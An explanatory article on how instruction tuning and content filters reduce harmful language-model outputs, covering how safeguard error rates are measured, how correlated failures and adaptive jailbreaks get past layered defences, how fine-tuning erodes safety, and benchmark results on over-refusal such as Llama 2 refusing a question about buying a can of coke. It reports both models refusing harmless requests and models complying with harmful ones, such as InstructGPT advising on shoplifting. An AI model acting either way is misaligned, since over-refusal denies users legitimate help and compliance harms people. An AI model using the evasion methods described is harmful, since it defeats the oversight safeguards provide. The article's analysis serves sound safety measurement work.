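# How well content filters and instruction tuning reduce harmful outputs from language models

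## Where safeguards act and how their effect is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train large models on huge collections of text, much of it from the open internet, which contains abuse, propaganda and instructions for hurting people. A model trained on this material can produce similar text. General-purpose chatbots run on such models, and their makers try to keep certain kinds of text from reaching users.

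A harmful output is text that a stated policy forbids, such as abuse, encouragement of self-harm, or usable help with violence. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) also count plain inaccuracy among the outputs that developers want to control, though inaccuracy mostly needs other remedies.

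Developers rely on two main kinds of safeguard, instruction tuning and content filters. Instruction tuning trains a model further, on examples or human ratings of responses, to do what users ask but decline some requests. A content filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's input, the model's output or both, and can block them. No safeguard is reliable alone, and Ji and colleagues note that developers almost always combine several.

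### The path of a request

A user might ask a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is almost certainly harmless, but it shares most of its words with a request for a way to poison someone, so safeguards can easily misclassify it.

Much of what a model outputs depends on the training data its developer chose months earlier. The developer may have removed some material from that data, a step known as training-data filtering. A developer can prevent a model from learning something only at this stage. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists this timing as a drawback because developers cannot apply the method to a model that already exists. Filtering can also remove useful material. For example, deleting every text about toxic gases would also delete the safety warnings.

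Training on that data produces the base model, which only predicts text and has not been trained to refuse requests. It may answer the question about cleaning products, or it may add five more questions, as if it were writing a web page.

Instruction tuning shapes how a language model usually responds to requests. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI, a variant from the company Anthropic, replaces most of the human ranking with a model's judgements against a list of written principles. Safety tuning, the part of this training that concerns harmful requests, changes what the model tends to write but leaves most of what it has learned in place. It can also make the model decline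 harmless requests, such as a question about cleaning products, along with dangerous ones.

The system usually places the developer's instructions before the user's question. These instructions, called the system prompt, are hidden from the user and set the model's role and limits in one product. The wishes of the developer, user and model maker can conflict, so makers rank them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, no instruction permits the model to help make a bomb, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can generally get one despite the default against abuse. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows for refusals and for "safe completion", an answer that stays within the safety limits. A test that counts only refusals as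 safe will wrongly mark such answers as unsafe.

An input filter, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples, may check the question before it reaches the model. Because the filter processes only the request, two chemical names and the word "mix" may be enough for it to block a sensible question. If the question passes, the model writes a response or a refusal. Most systems pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get an answer on one occasion and a refusal on the next. An output filter may then check the response before the user sees it. The response is better evidence than the question, because a list of warnings and a recipe look different even when the questions that prompted them were similar. Clifford mentions that at this stage the developer can also generate several answers and show only the one that scores best for safety, and can warn or ban users whose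 requests the filters keep blocking.

Who decides at each stage depends on how the product reaches the user. The model maker may run its own chatbot. A downstream developer, anyone who builds on someone else's model, may send requests through the maker's API (application programming interface) to a model on the maker's servers. The developer may instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

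| Stage | What it can change | Maker's own chatbot | Product on the maker's API | Product on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model can learn | Model maker | Model maker | Model maker, before release |
| Base model | What the model is able to write | Model maker | Model maker | Model maker, then anyone who retrains it |
| Instruction tuning | Which requests the model answers | Model maker | Model maker | Model maker, then anyone who retrains it |
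| Developer's instructions | Role, tone and limits in one product | Model maker | Downstream developer, under the maker's hard rules | Downstream developer |
| Input filter | Whether the request reaches the model | Model maker | Either or both | Downstream developer, if anyone |
| Model response | The text itself | Runs on the maker's servers | Runs on the maker's servers | Runs wherever the downstream developer chooses |
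| Output filter | Whether the response reaches the user | Model maker | Either or both | Downstream developer, if anyone |

Safeguards are easiest to remove from open-weight models. Filters and system prompts are software around the model, and Clifford notes that whoever runs a downloaded model can often disable them by changing a few lines of code. Safety tuning is contained in the model's parameters, but further training can undo it. This has led to interest in changing the training data of open-weight models, the approach that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests.

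A score for "the model" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which configuration was tested. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a report on work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn that an attack that works on a bare model may fail against a finished product. They also warn that testers who ignore the filters and databases around a model will miss weaknesses in them.

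### Five rates

A test sends a set of requests through some configuration. A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether each response counts as harmful. From the counts come five rates:

- harmful-response rate = harmful requests that receive a harmful output ÷ all harmful requests in the test
- attack success rate = the same fraction, when the requests are disguised or otherwise built to defeat safeguards
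- false-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refuses or a filter blocks ÷ all harmless requests in the test
- recall = harmful items that a filter blocks ÷ all harmful items that it examines
- precision = harmful items that a filter blocks ÷ all items that it blocks

Recall and precision describe a filter. The other three can describe a bare model or a whole product.

Each of these fractions depends on what the tester includes in the denominator. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of a rule on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have a harmful-response rate of 100% in that category, even though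 only one of its answers would, by their judgment, clearly break the policy.

The measured false-refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a detector to block 1% of a general collection of instructions. At the same setting, it blocked 26% of a second collection, which contained harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Ordinary traffic is presumably closer to the general collection, but a false-refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

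Judges add errors of their own, quite apart from disputes over what should count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a test with one response per request:

measured rate = (judge's true-positive rate × true rate) + (judge's false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. If 2% of a system's responses are harmful, and the judge recognises 90% of those and wrongly marks 4% of the rest, the measured rate is 1.8% plus 3.9%, or 5.7%. As safeguards lower the true rate, false positives make up a larger share of the measured rate.

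### One million requests

The rarity of harmful requests distorts measures of a filter's performance in the same way. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful under its policy. The model refuses 80 of the harmful requests and answers 20, so its harmful-response rate is 20%. For simplicity, assume it answers every harmless request.

The developer now adds an output filter that catches 90% of those harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. The filter stops 18 of the 20 and 2 reach users, so the harmful-response rate of the whole system falls to 2%. The filter also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests.

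On live traffic, the filter stops 18 of 20 harmful answers, a recall of 90%, and wrongly blocks about 1,000 of 999,900 harmless requests, a false-refusal rate of one in a thousand. Its precision is therefore 18 ÷ 1,018, or about 1.8%, which means it blocks some 56 harmless requests for each harmful answer it stops. On a test with 100 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones, the same filter would catch 90 of the harmful answers and wrongly block an average of 0.1 harmless ones, for a precision of 99.9%. Precision is higher on the test only because harmful answers make up a larger share of the material. To reach even 50% precision on the live traffic, the developer would have to cut wrongful blocks to 18 in 999,900, or about 0.0018%.

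Most filters produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches a larger share of harmful content but also wrongly blocks more harmless content. Whether preventing 18 harmful answers justifies wrongly blocking 1,000 users depends on what the answers contain. It probably doesn't if they are crude jokes, but it does if they offer usable help with mass violence.

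### When two safeguards miss the same requests

Harmful answers fall from 20 to 2 only if the filter works as well on the harmful answers that the tuned model still produces as it does on harmful answers in general. A developer who tests the two safeguards separately has no evidence that it does.

Suppose the developer has an unprotected model write harmful answers to all 100 requests, then tests the filter alone on those answers. The filter catches 90 of them, a recall of 90%, as before. But the safety-tuned model also fails to refuse 8 of the 10 requests whose answers the filter missed.

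| | Filter catches the answer | Filter misses the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses the request | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Model answers the request | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

In use, the filter matters only for the 20 harmful requests that the model answers. It catches 12 of them (60%), so 8 harmful answers reach users. That is four times the number estimated from the separate scores, though still far fewer than the 20 that would reach users without the filter. The same scores are also consistent with 0 harmful answers reaching users, if the model refuses every request the filter misses, or with 10, if it answers all of them.

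The optimistic figure comes from multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule: when layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of the chances that it passes each. For the example this is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact expression for two layers that examine the same input, with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

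share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero when they fail independently. With p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 0.12 and the result is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, which matches the 8 answers in 100 shown in the table.

Other branches of engineering have long used defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as the use of multiple protections so that safety can survive the failure of some. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws its lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, cautions that even a fairly small common cause of failure can dominate the risk that two barriers fail together. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail once in 10,000 cases. Adding a shared fault that disables both in one case per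 1,000 makes joint failure about eleven times as likely.

Safeguards on a language model could share a weakness for many reasons. For example, the same labelled examples may have taught the model to refuse and the filter to block, or both may have seen little text in the user's language. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested for shared weaknesses by separately attacking seven safeguards around a small open-weight model, using 100 harmful tasks. The attacks tended to succeed on the same tasks. Some tasks were easier to elicit from the unprotected model, and this difference accounted for 71% of the association, excluding pairs that included the dedicated filter model. They could not show that any particular pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond this.

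Testing the safeguards together is more informative. Six of them combined let through attacks on 57% of the tasks, compared with the 47% implied by testing them separately. All seven combined refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with an implied 60%. The model was old and weak and the harmless prompts were deliberately awkward, so these percentages don't carry over to commercial products. The useful finding is that the separate scores were too favourable on both harm and false refusals.

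Overlap between the safeguards' errors has the opposite effect on harmless requests, where it reduces the total number refused. If the model wrongly refuses 4,000 harmless requests and the filter would wrongly block 1,000, the system turns away 4,000 when the model already refuses all the ones the filter would block, and 5,000 when the two sets don't overlap. Developers would therefore like safeguards that miss different harmful requests but wrongly refuse the same harmless ones.

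### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The example assumes that the 100 harmful requests were not chosen to get past the safeguards, but an attacker would search for the 8 that do. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce an output that its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%. The value 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. One attack had scored 89% and another 31%, but the researchers had drawn 392 responses per request for the first and kept the most promising, while they had drawn only one for the second. The scores therefore could not show which attack was better. The *International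 AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the number of attempts with its figure, reporting that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time with ten attempts. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, the same result would be under 7% per attempt, which sounds much safer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users can receive harmful outputs without trying to, which they think is probably worse than an attacker eliciting them deliberately. The harmful-response rate on undisguised requests is a better guide than the attack success rate to what a distressed person might read. The attack success rate is more useful for estimating what a determined attacker can extract.

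Testers use benchmarks and red-teaming to measure both. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with one scoring rule for many models. It is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but it covers only harms that its designers had thought of. In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures and change their approach as they go. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no benchmark yet contains, which may then be added to the next benchmark.

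Measured resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on whether the test uses fixed attacks or attacks that adapt to the defence. A fixed test set contains attacks that worked against earlier models. Defenders can train on those prompts or close variants, and a filter can learn to recognise them without getting any better at recognising harm. A low attack success rate then shows that the old attacks no longer work, but a real attacker who is blocked will try a different one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. They allowed the attacker generous computing power, so their results show a worst case, not what a casual user would achieve.

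Even adaptive testing covers only the attacks that somebody tried. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the strongest safeguard, a dedicated filter model, let through 3% of one family of adaptive attacks and 19% of another, even though the more successful family used about a thirtieth as many attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, lists red-teaming and fixed datasets as separate kinds of evidence and asks developers to retest regularly because new jailbreaks keep appearing. When all 300 attempts against the full set of seven safeguards on a second, more cautious model failed, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that they had found no successful attack within their search budget, rather than that the success rate was zero.

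## InstructGPT: does learning to follow instructions make a model less toxic?

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model that followed instructions poorly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Researchers had already used the method for simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. OpenAI applied it to nearly everything its customers asked for. Much of the instruction tuning of later chatbots builds on that work.

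OpenAI mainly aimed to make the model more useful, and it succeeded. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3. The effect on toxic output was smaller and depended on the instruction in the prompt.

### Three training steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their ability to recognise sensitive or harmful text. They first wrote good answers to prompts, some from customers and some of their own. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for the later stages of training.

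Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training the reward model means minimising this loss:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

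Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The reward model has parameters θ and gives answer y the score r_θ(x, y). K is the number of answers in the ranking, C(K, 2) is the number of pairs they form, and E is an average over the contractors' comparisons. σ converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a contractor prefers y_w. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging, compared with 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

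In the last step, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers to customers' prompts. A model trained on the score alone can drift towards odd text that scores well without being good. OpenAI therefore maximised an objective with two further terms:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E_pretrain[log π_RL(x)]

The model in training has parameters φ and gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_RL(y | x). The supervised model gives the same answer with probability π_SFT(y | x). The β term penalizes the model in training for diverging from the supervised model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that is 100 times as likely as it was under the supervised model loses about 0.09 points of reward.

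The term with γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. Models tuned without it became worse at some standard tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and adding it reversed most of the decline. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the term could also preserve unwanted behaviour found in the original data.

Neither formula contains a term for harm. The reward reflects what the contractors preferred, and OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues considered training the model to refuse some requests, but left this for later because applications differ in how much risk they can accept and the model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.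 InstructGPT therefore received very little of what developers now call safety tuning.

### Toxicity under three instructions

To measure toxicity, OpenAI used the test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of about 100,000 prompts for studying toxic text from language models. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, describes the same test. The test's designers split sentences in two, and the model writes an ending for each opening. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, then estimates the probability that people would consider the ending rude, disrespectful or likely to make them leave a conversation. Because the test only measures abusive language, it would miss a polite answer that helps someone commit a crime.

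OpenAI drew 5,000 openings, spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic, so the scores are higher than they would be for a typical sample. Each model completed them under three conditions: no instruction, an instruction to be polite and respectful, and an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the mean toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models with 175 billion parameters.

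| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. The instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score and left GPT-3's almost unchanged. The instruction to be offensive raised both scores, InstructGPT's by about three times as much. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.204 for InstructGPT and 0.054 for GPT-3.

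Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both models are told to be respectful. The mean scores in the table differ by only 16%. The number of toxic outputs and the mean score need not fall by the same proportion, but the smaller difference is a reason to treat the 25% figure with some caution.

Contractors also rated the endings for 1,729 of the openings, with and without the respectful instruction. They judged how toxic each ending was, whether it was more toxic than one would expect from the opening, and how plausible it was as a continuation. Like the classifier, they found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were instructed to be respectful and about equally toxic otherwise. They rated the supervised model the least toxic of the three, but found its endings the least plausible and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues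 suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text.

The best explanation is that tuning made the model follow instructions, so how harmful its output was depended on what someone asked for. A downstream developer who placed the respectful instruction before every request would have got milder output than GPT-3 could produce, while a user who wanted abuse would have got more of it. The experiment never combined a respectful instruction from a developer with an offensive one from a user, so it can't show which one the model would have followed.

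Training InstructGPT to follow instructions also affected how it responded to requests for harmful help, which the toxicity test doesn't cover. Ouyang and colleagues print the two models' responses to a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced a list of other dubious questions, while InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of advice on shoplifting. GPT-3's inability to follow instructions had offered a little protection against such requests, and instruction tuning removed it. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such answers occurred, but they describe the tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

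OpenAI's contractors checked answers to customers' prompts for violent content, sexual content, harmful advice and similar faults, but these were too rare for any difference between the models to be statistically significant. Early in the project, the contractors also marked answers as "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that label because it required too much guessing about what a customer would do with the text.

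### Llama and Gemma before and after tuning

By 2024 several large developers had released small open-weight models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) did so in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* for two generations of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemma. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the project.) They also included two Phi models, for which Microsoft had released only the tuned version.

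The test used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from *RealToxicityPrompts*, another 1,000 from those with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the most likely next one, and a classifier labeled the result as toxic or not. The classifier defines toxicity as abuse aimed at groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, which is narrower than the Perspective API's definition.

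After measuring the released models, they trained each tuned model further with a single pass through Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the company Databricks. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic material. They used low-rank adaptation, a method that needs little compute and trains a small number of parameters added to the model. The table shows the share of outputs that the classifier marked as toxic.

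| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning reduced toxicity in all four pairs, by about a third for Llama-2 and about nine-tenths for Gemma-2. Unlike InstructGPT, the tuned models were less toxic even without an instruction to be respectful. This is probably because Meta and Google were by then tuning for safety as well as instruction-following, as their documentation describes, though the models and the classifier also differ from OpenAI's.

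For Llama-2, the improvement came entirely from the severe prompts, where the toxic share fell from 15.2% to 7.8%. The share rose slightly on the random prompts, from 2.2% to 2.8%, and rose from 7% to 15% on the prompts about gender, though that set has only 100 prompts.

A later test of the same Llama-3.1 pair found far higher toxicity rates on toxic prompts. Hawkins and colleagues had found rates of 14.0% for the base model and 7.2% for the tuned one on their severe prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) used toxic and non-toxic prompts from another collection and scored the outputs with the Perspective API. The rate was 98.75% for the base model and 62.79% for the tuned one on toxic prompts, and 20.33% and 2.58% on non-toxic prompts. For a Mistral pair, tuning lowered the rate from 99.50% to 79.26% on toxic prompts and from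 21.67% to 4.67% on non-toxic ones.

Part of the gap must come from the classifiers, since the Perspective API also counts swearing that targets nobody. The definition of the rate may explain more of it. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as an average toxicity score, but some of their percentages exceed the maximum scores printed beside them, so they may instead be the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output. Their figures are more useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version than for judging how toxic either one is. Tuning helped in both tests, but the tuned Llama still produced toxic text more often in response to openly toxic prompts than to other prompts.

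Further training on Dolly undid most or all of the improvement in three of the four pairs. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model, and both Phi models also became more toxic. Llama-2's toxicity fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms. Further training may make a model forget its safety tuning, which should return its toxicity to the base model's level. Alternatively, the model may learn patterns from the new data, so different models trained on the same data should end up with similar levels of toxicity. Their table offers some support for the second explanation. After training on Dolly, all six models were between 5.8% and 8.8%, although they had started between 0.6% and 6.3%. Gemma-2B also ended above its base model, which forgetting alone wouldn't explain. But the base models were not far apart either, and an experiment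 with one dataset can't separate the two explanations with any confidence.

They also tested twelve variants that other people had made from the tuned models and shared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A variant's toxicity was hard to predict from its stated purpose. A Chinese-language version of Llama-3.1 produced toxic text on 10.2% of the severe prompts and a German-focused version on 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for the model they both came from. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B had a total rate of 2.4%, about double the original's. None of the twelve came with published safety results, so a developer choosing among them would have had to test their toxicity. Twelve models are too few to show how often public fine-tunes lose their safety tuning.

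The strangest results came from two variants designed not to refuse requests. The Llama-2 variant produced toxic text 10.0% of the time, up from 6.3% for the original, while the Gemma-2 variant's rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. Hawkins and colleagues note that different methods or data could explain this. A model can also stop refusing requests and stay polite, a change that would be hard to detect with a test made mostly of unfinished sentences.

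### From toxic sentences to harmful requests

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) provides direct evidence that refusing harmful requests and avoiding toxic language are different things. It tracked Llama and Mistral models during further training on Dolly. The longer Llama trained, the more harmful requests it fulfilled on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, yet the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed. Mistral's answers did become more toxic, and a few were extremely toxic even though the average stayed fairly low.

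Many recent comparisons therefore count how often a model complies with a harmful request. The most informative one uses OLMo 3, an open-weight model family, because the Allen Institute for AI released versions from successive stages of its training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, a 2026 paper, tested twelve of these versions, each with 7 billion parameters.

The table gives harmful-response rates from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) on SORRY-Bench and a second benchmark, AILuminate. "Instruct" is the ordinary chat branch, and "Think" is a branch trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

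| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised training | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised training | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The final Instruct model's harmful-response rate on SORRY-Bench was nine-tenths lower than the base model's, which was 39%. The base model's rate was probably no higher because base models often fail to give a usable answer to any question, as GPT-3 did with the one about shoplifting, and not because it tended to refuse harmful requests.

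The main change since 2022 is that training data now usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas OpenAI's contractors rewarded helpfulness first. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the supervised data contained 91,642 such examples, or 4.2% of the training signal. The study also found that, across several model families, base models almost never refused, while tuned versions refused reliably. It concludes that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning.

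Later stages of that tuning can undo some of the improvement. The harmful-response rate rose in both OLMo branches when supervised training was followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model's rate on AILuminate was still twice what it had been after supervised training. InstructGPT had earlier shown a similar pattern. Its supervised version was less toxic than its final version when neither was instructed to be respectful.

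OLMo also comes in versions trained by reinforcement learning without the supervised stage. One of them, trained for general tasks, had a higher harmful-response rate than the base model on both benchmarks. Another, trained on mathematics, had a rate of 39.2% on AILuminate, compared with the base model's 35.4%. These versions differ in their data as well as their training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It is consistent with OpenAI's 2022 result, in which a model rewarded mainly for being helpful was less toxic only when someone asked it to be.

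## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: how many safety examples are enough?

By 2023 anyone with a modest budget could turn an open-weight base model into a chatbot. Many people did so with general instruction data that contained few refusals, so their models, like InstructGPT, learned mainly to be helpful. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how such models respond to harmful requests and how many safety examples are needed to make them safer. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the training data, made the responses much less harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, the model also refused many harmless requests.

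### Seven amounts of safety data

Bianchi and colleagues trained three base models: Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion. The general training data was 20,000 instructions and responses sampled from Alpaca, a public dataset written largely by a language model. They added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to this data.

The safety examples came from questions that hired workers had asked to provoke harmful responses from a chatbot. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrote 2,000 of them as instructions and wrote a safe response to each, usually a refusal. The researchers then reviewed the responses by hand.

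"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" tested the models on 100 malicious instructions, 100 harmful questions, 178 requests for hateful text, 40 instructions on controversial subjects and 100 about physically dangerous acts. It didn't follow any company's policy, and defined a safe model as one that doesn't follow malicious instructions or generate toxic content.

A classifier trained on human ratings scored each response for harm from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's moderation service scored it from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers also compared responses from different model versions without knowing which version had written each one. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge a source of bias in using an OpenAI service to grade the results, because an OpenAI model had written the refusals. Their own classifier marked some ordinary helpful answers as harmful because it was trained only on conversations meant to provoke harm.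 Another version, also trained on 2,000 helpful answers, showed the same pattern.

### What the first few hundred examples changed

Bianchi and colleagues read 50 responses to malicious instructions from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained without safety data and judged 44 unsafe. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. With 500, the mean score on malicious instructions was 1.22 out of 4. The paper plots the scores for the other amounts but doesn't print the values, so it is hard to tell exactly where the curve flattens. The larger LLaMA model and Falcon showed similar patterns.

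The safety examples had no visible effect on the model's general abilities. The table shows two measures of these abilities for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. AlpacaEval is the share of its responses that ChatGPT rated above those of an older OpenAI model, and BoolQ tests it on yes-or-no questions.

| Safety examples added | Share of all training examples | AlpacaEval | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.2% | 77.2% |
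| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2% | 76.9% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 31.8% | 77.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2% | 77.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8% | 77.2% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 33.5% | 77.3% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0% | 77.1% |

The differences on AlpacaEval are small enough to be due to chance. A developer who looked only at these columns would conclude that adding safety data has no drawbacks and would use all 2,000 examples.

The form of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions. Similarly, even the model trained without safety data usually disagreed when asked whether it believed a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to. A test that only asks a model for its views would therefore overestimate its safety.

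MPT-7B-chat also seems to have learned vague refusals from its training data, which included a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored 1.65 on the malicious instructions and often replied that it did not understand the request, a reply common in that dataset.

The estimate that a few hundred safety examples are enough comes from limited tests. Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests, not jailbreaks, and expected that experts would find ways around the training. They also didn't establish whether larger models need more examples. The result is best read as evidence that in 2023 developers of small models often skipped training that could have prevented many harmful responses at almost no expense.

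### Refusing to discuss a can of coke

Bianchi and colleagues tested for false refusals with 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. The model with 2,000 safety examples responded overcautiously to more than half of them. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model trained on that data could reduce its errors by learning to refuse requests that contain certain words, without learning to tell what the user wants.

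*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents the full test, which has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech, questions about video games and words with two meanings. When one prompt asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2, Meta's next model, replied that it couldn't help people obtain illegal substances. The test also has 200 harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Most of these were made by changing a few words of a harmless prompt.

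The researchers read every response themselves. They counted a response as a partial refusal if it both refused and answered, for example by warning against killing time and then suggesting ways to do it.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Partially refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
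| Mistral, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Meta's system prompt caused much of Llama 2's tendency to refuse harmless questions, and Meta withdrew it after Röttger and colleagues circulated their early results. Without it, Llama 2 still refused 60% of the harmless questions about violence in games, films and similar settings. Mistral refused almost no harmless prompts, but it complied with more harmful ones than the other models did. GPT-4 best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused all but one of the harmful prompts, and most of its false refusals were of questions about the private details of fictional characters.

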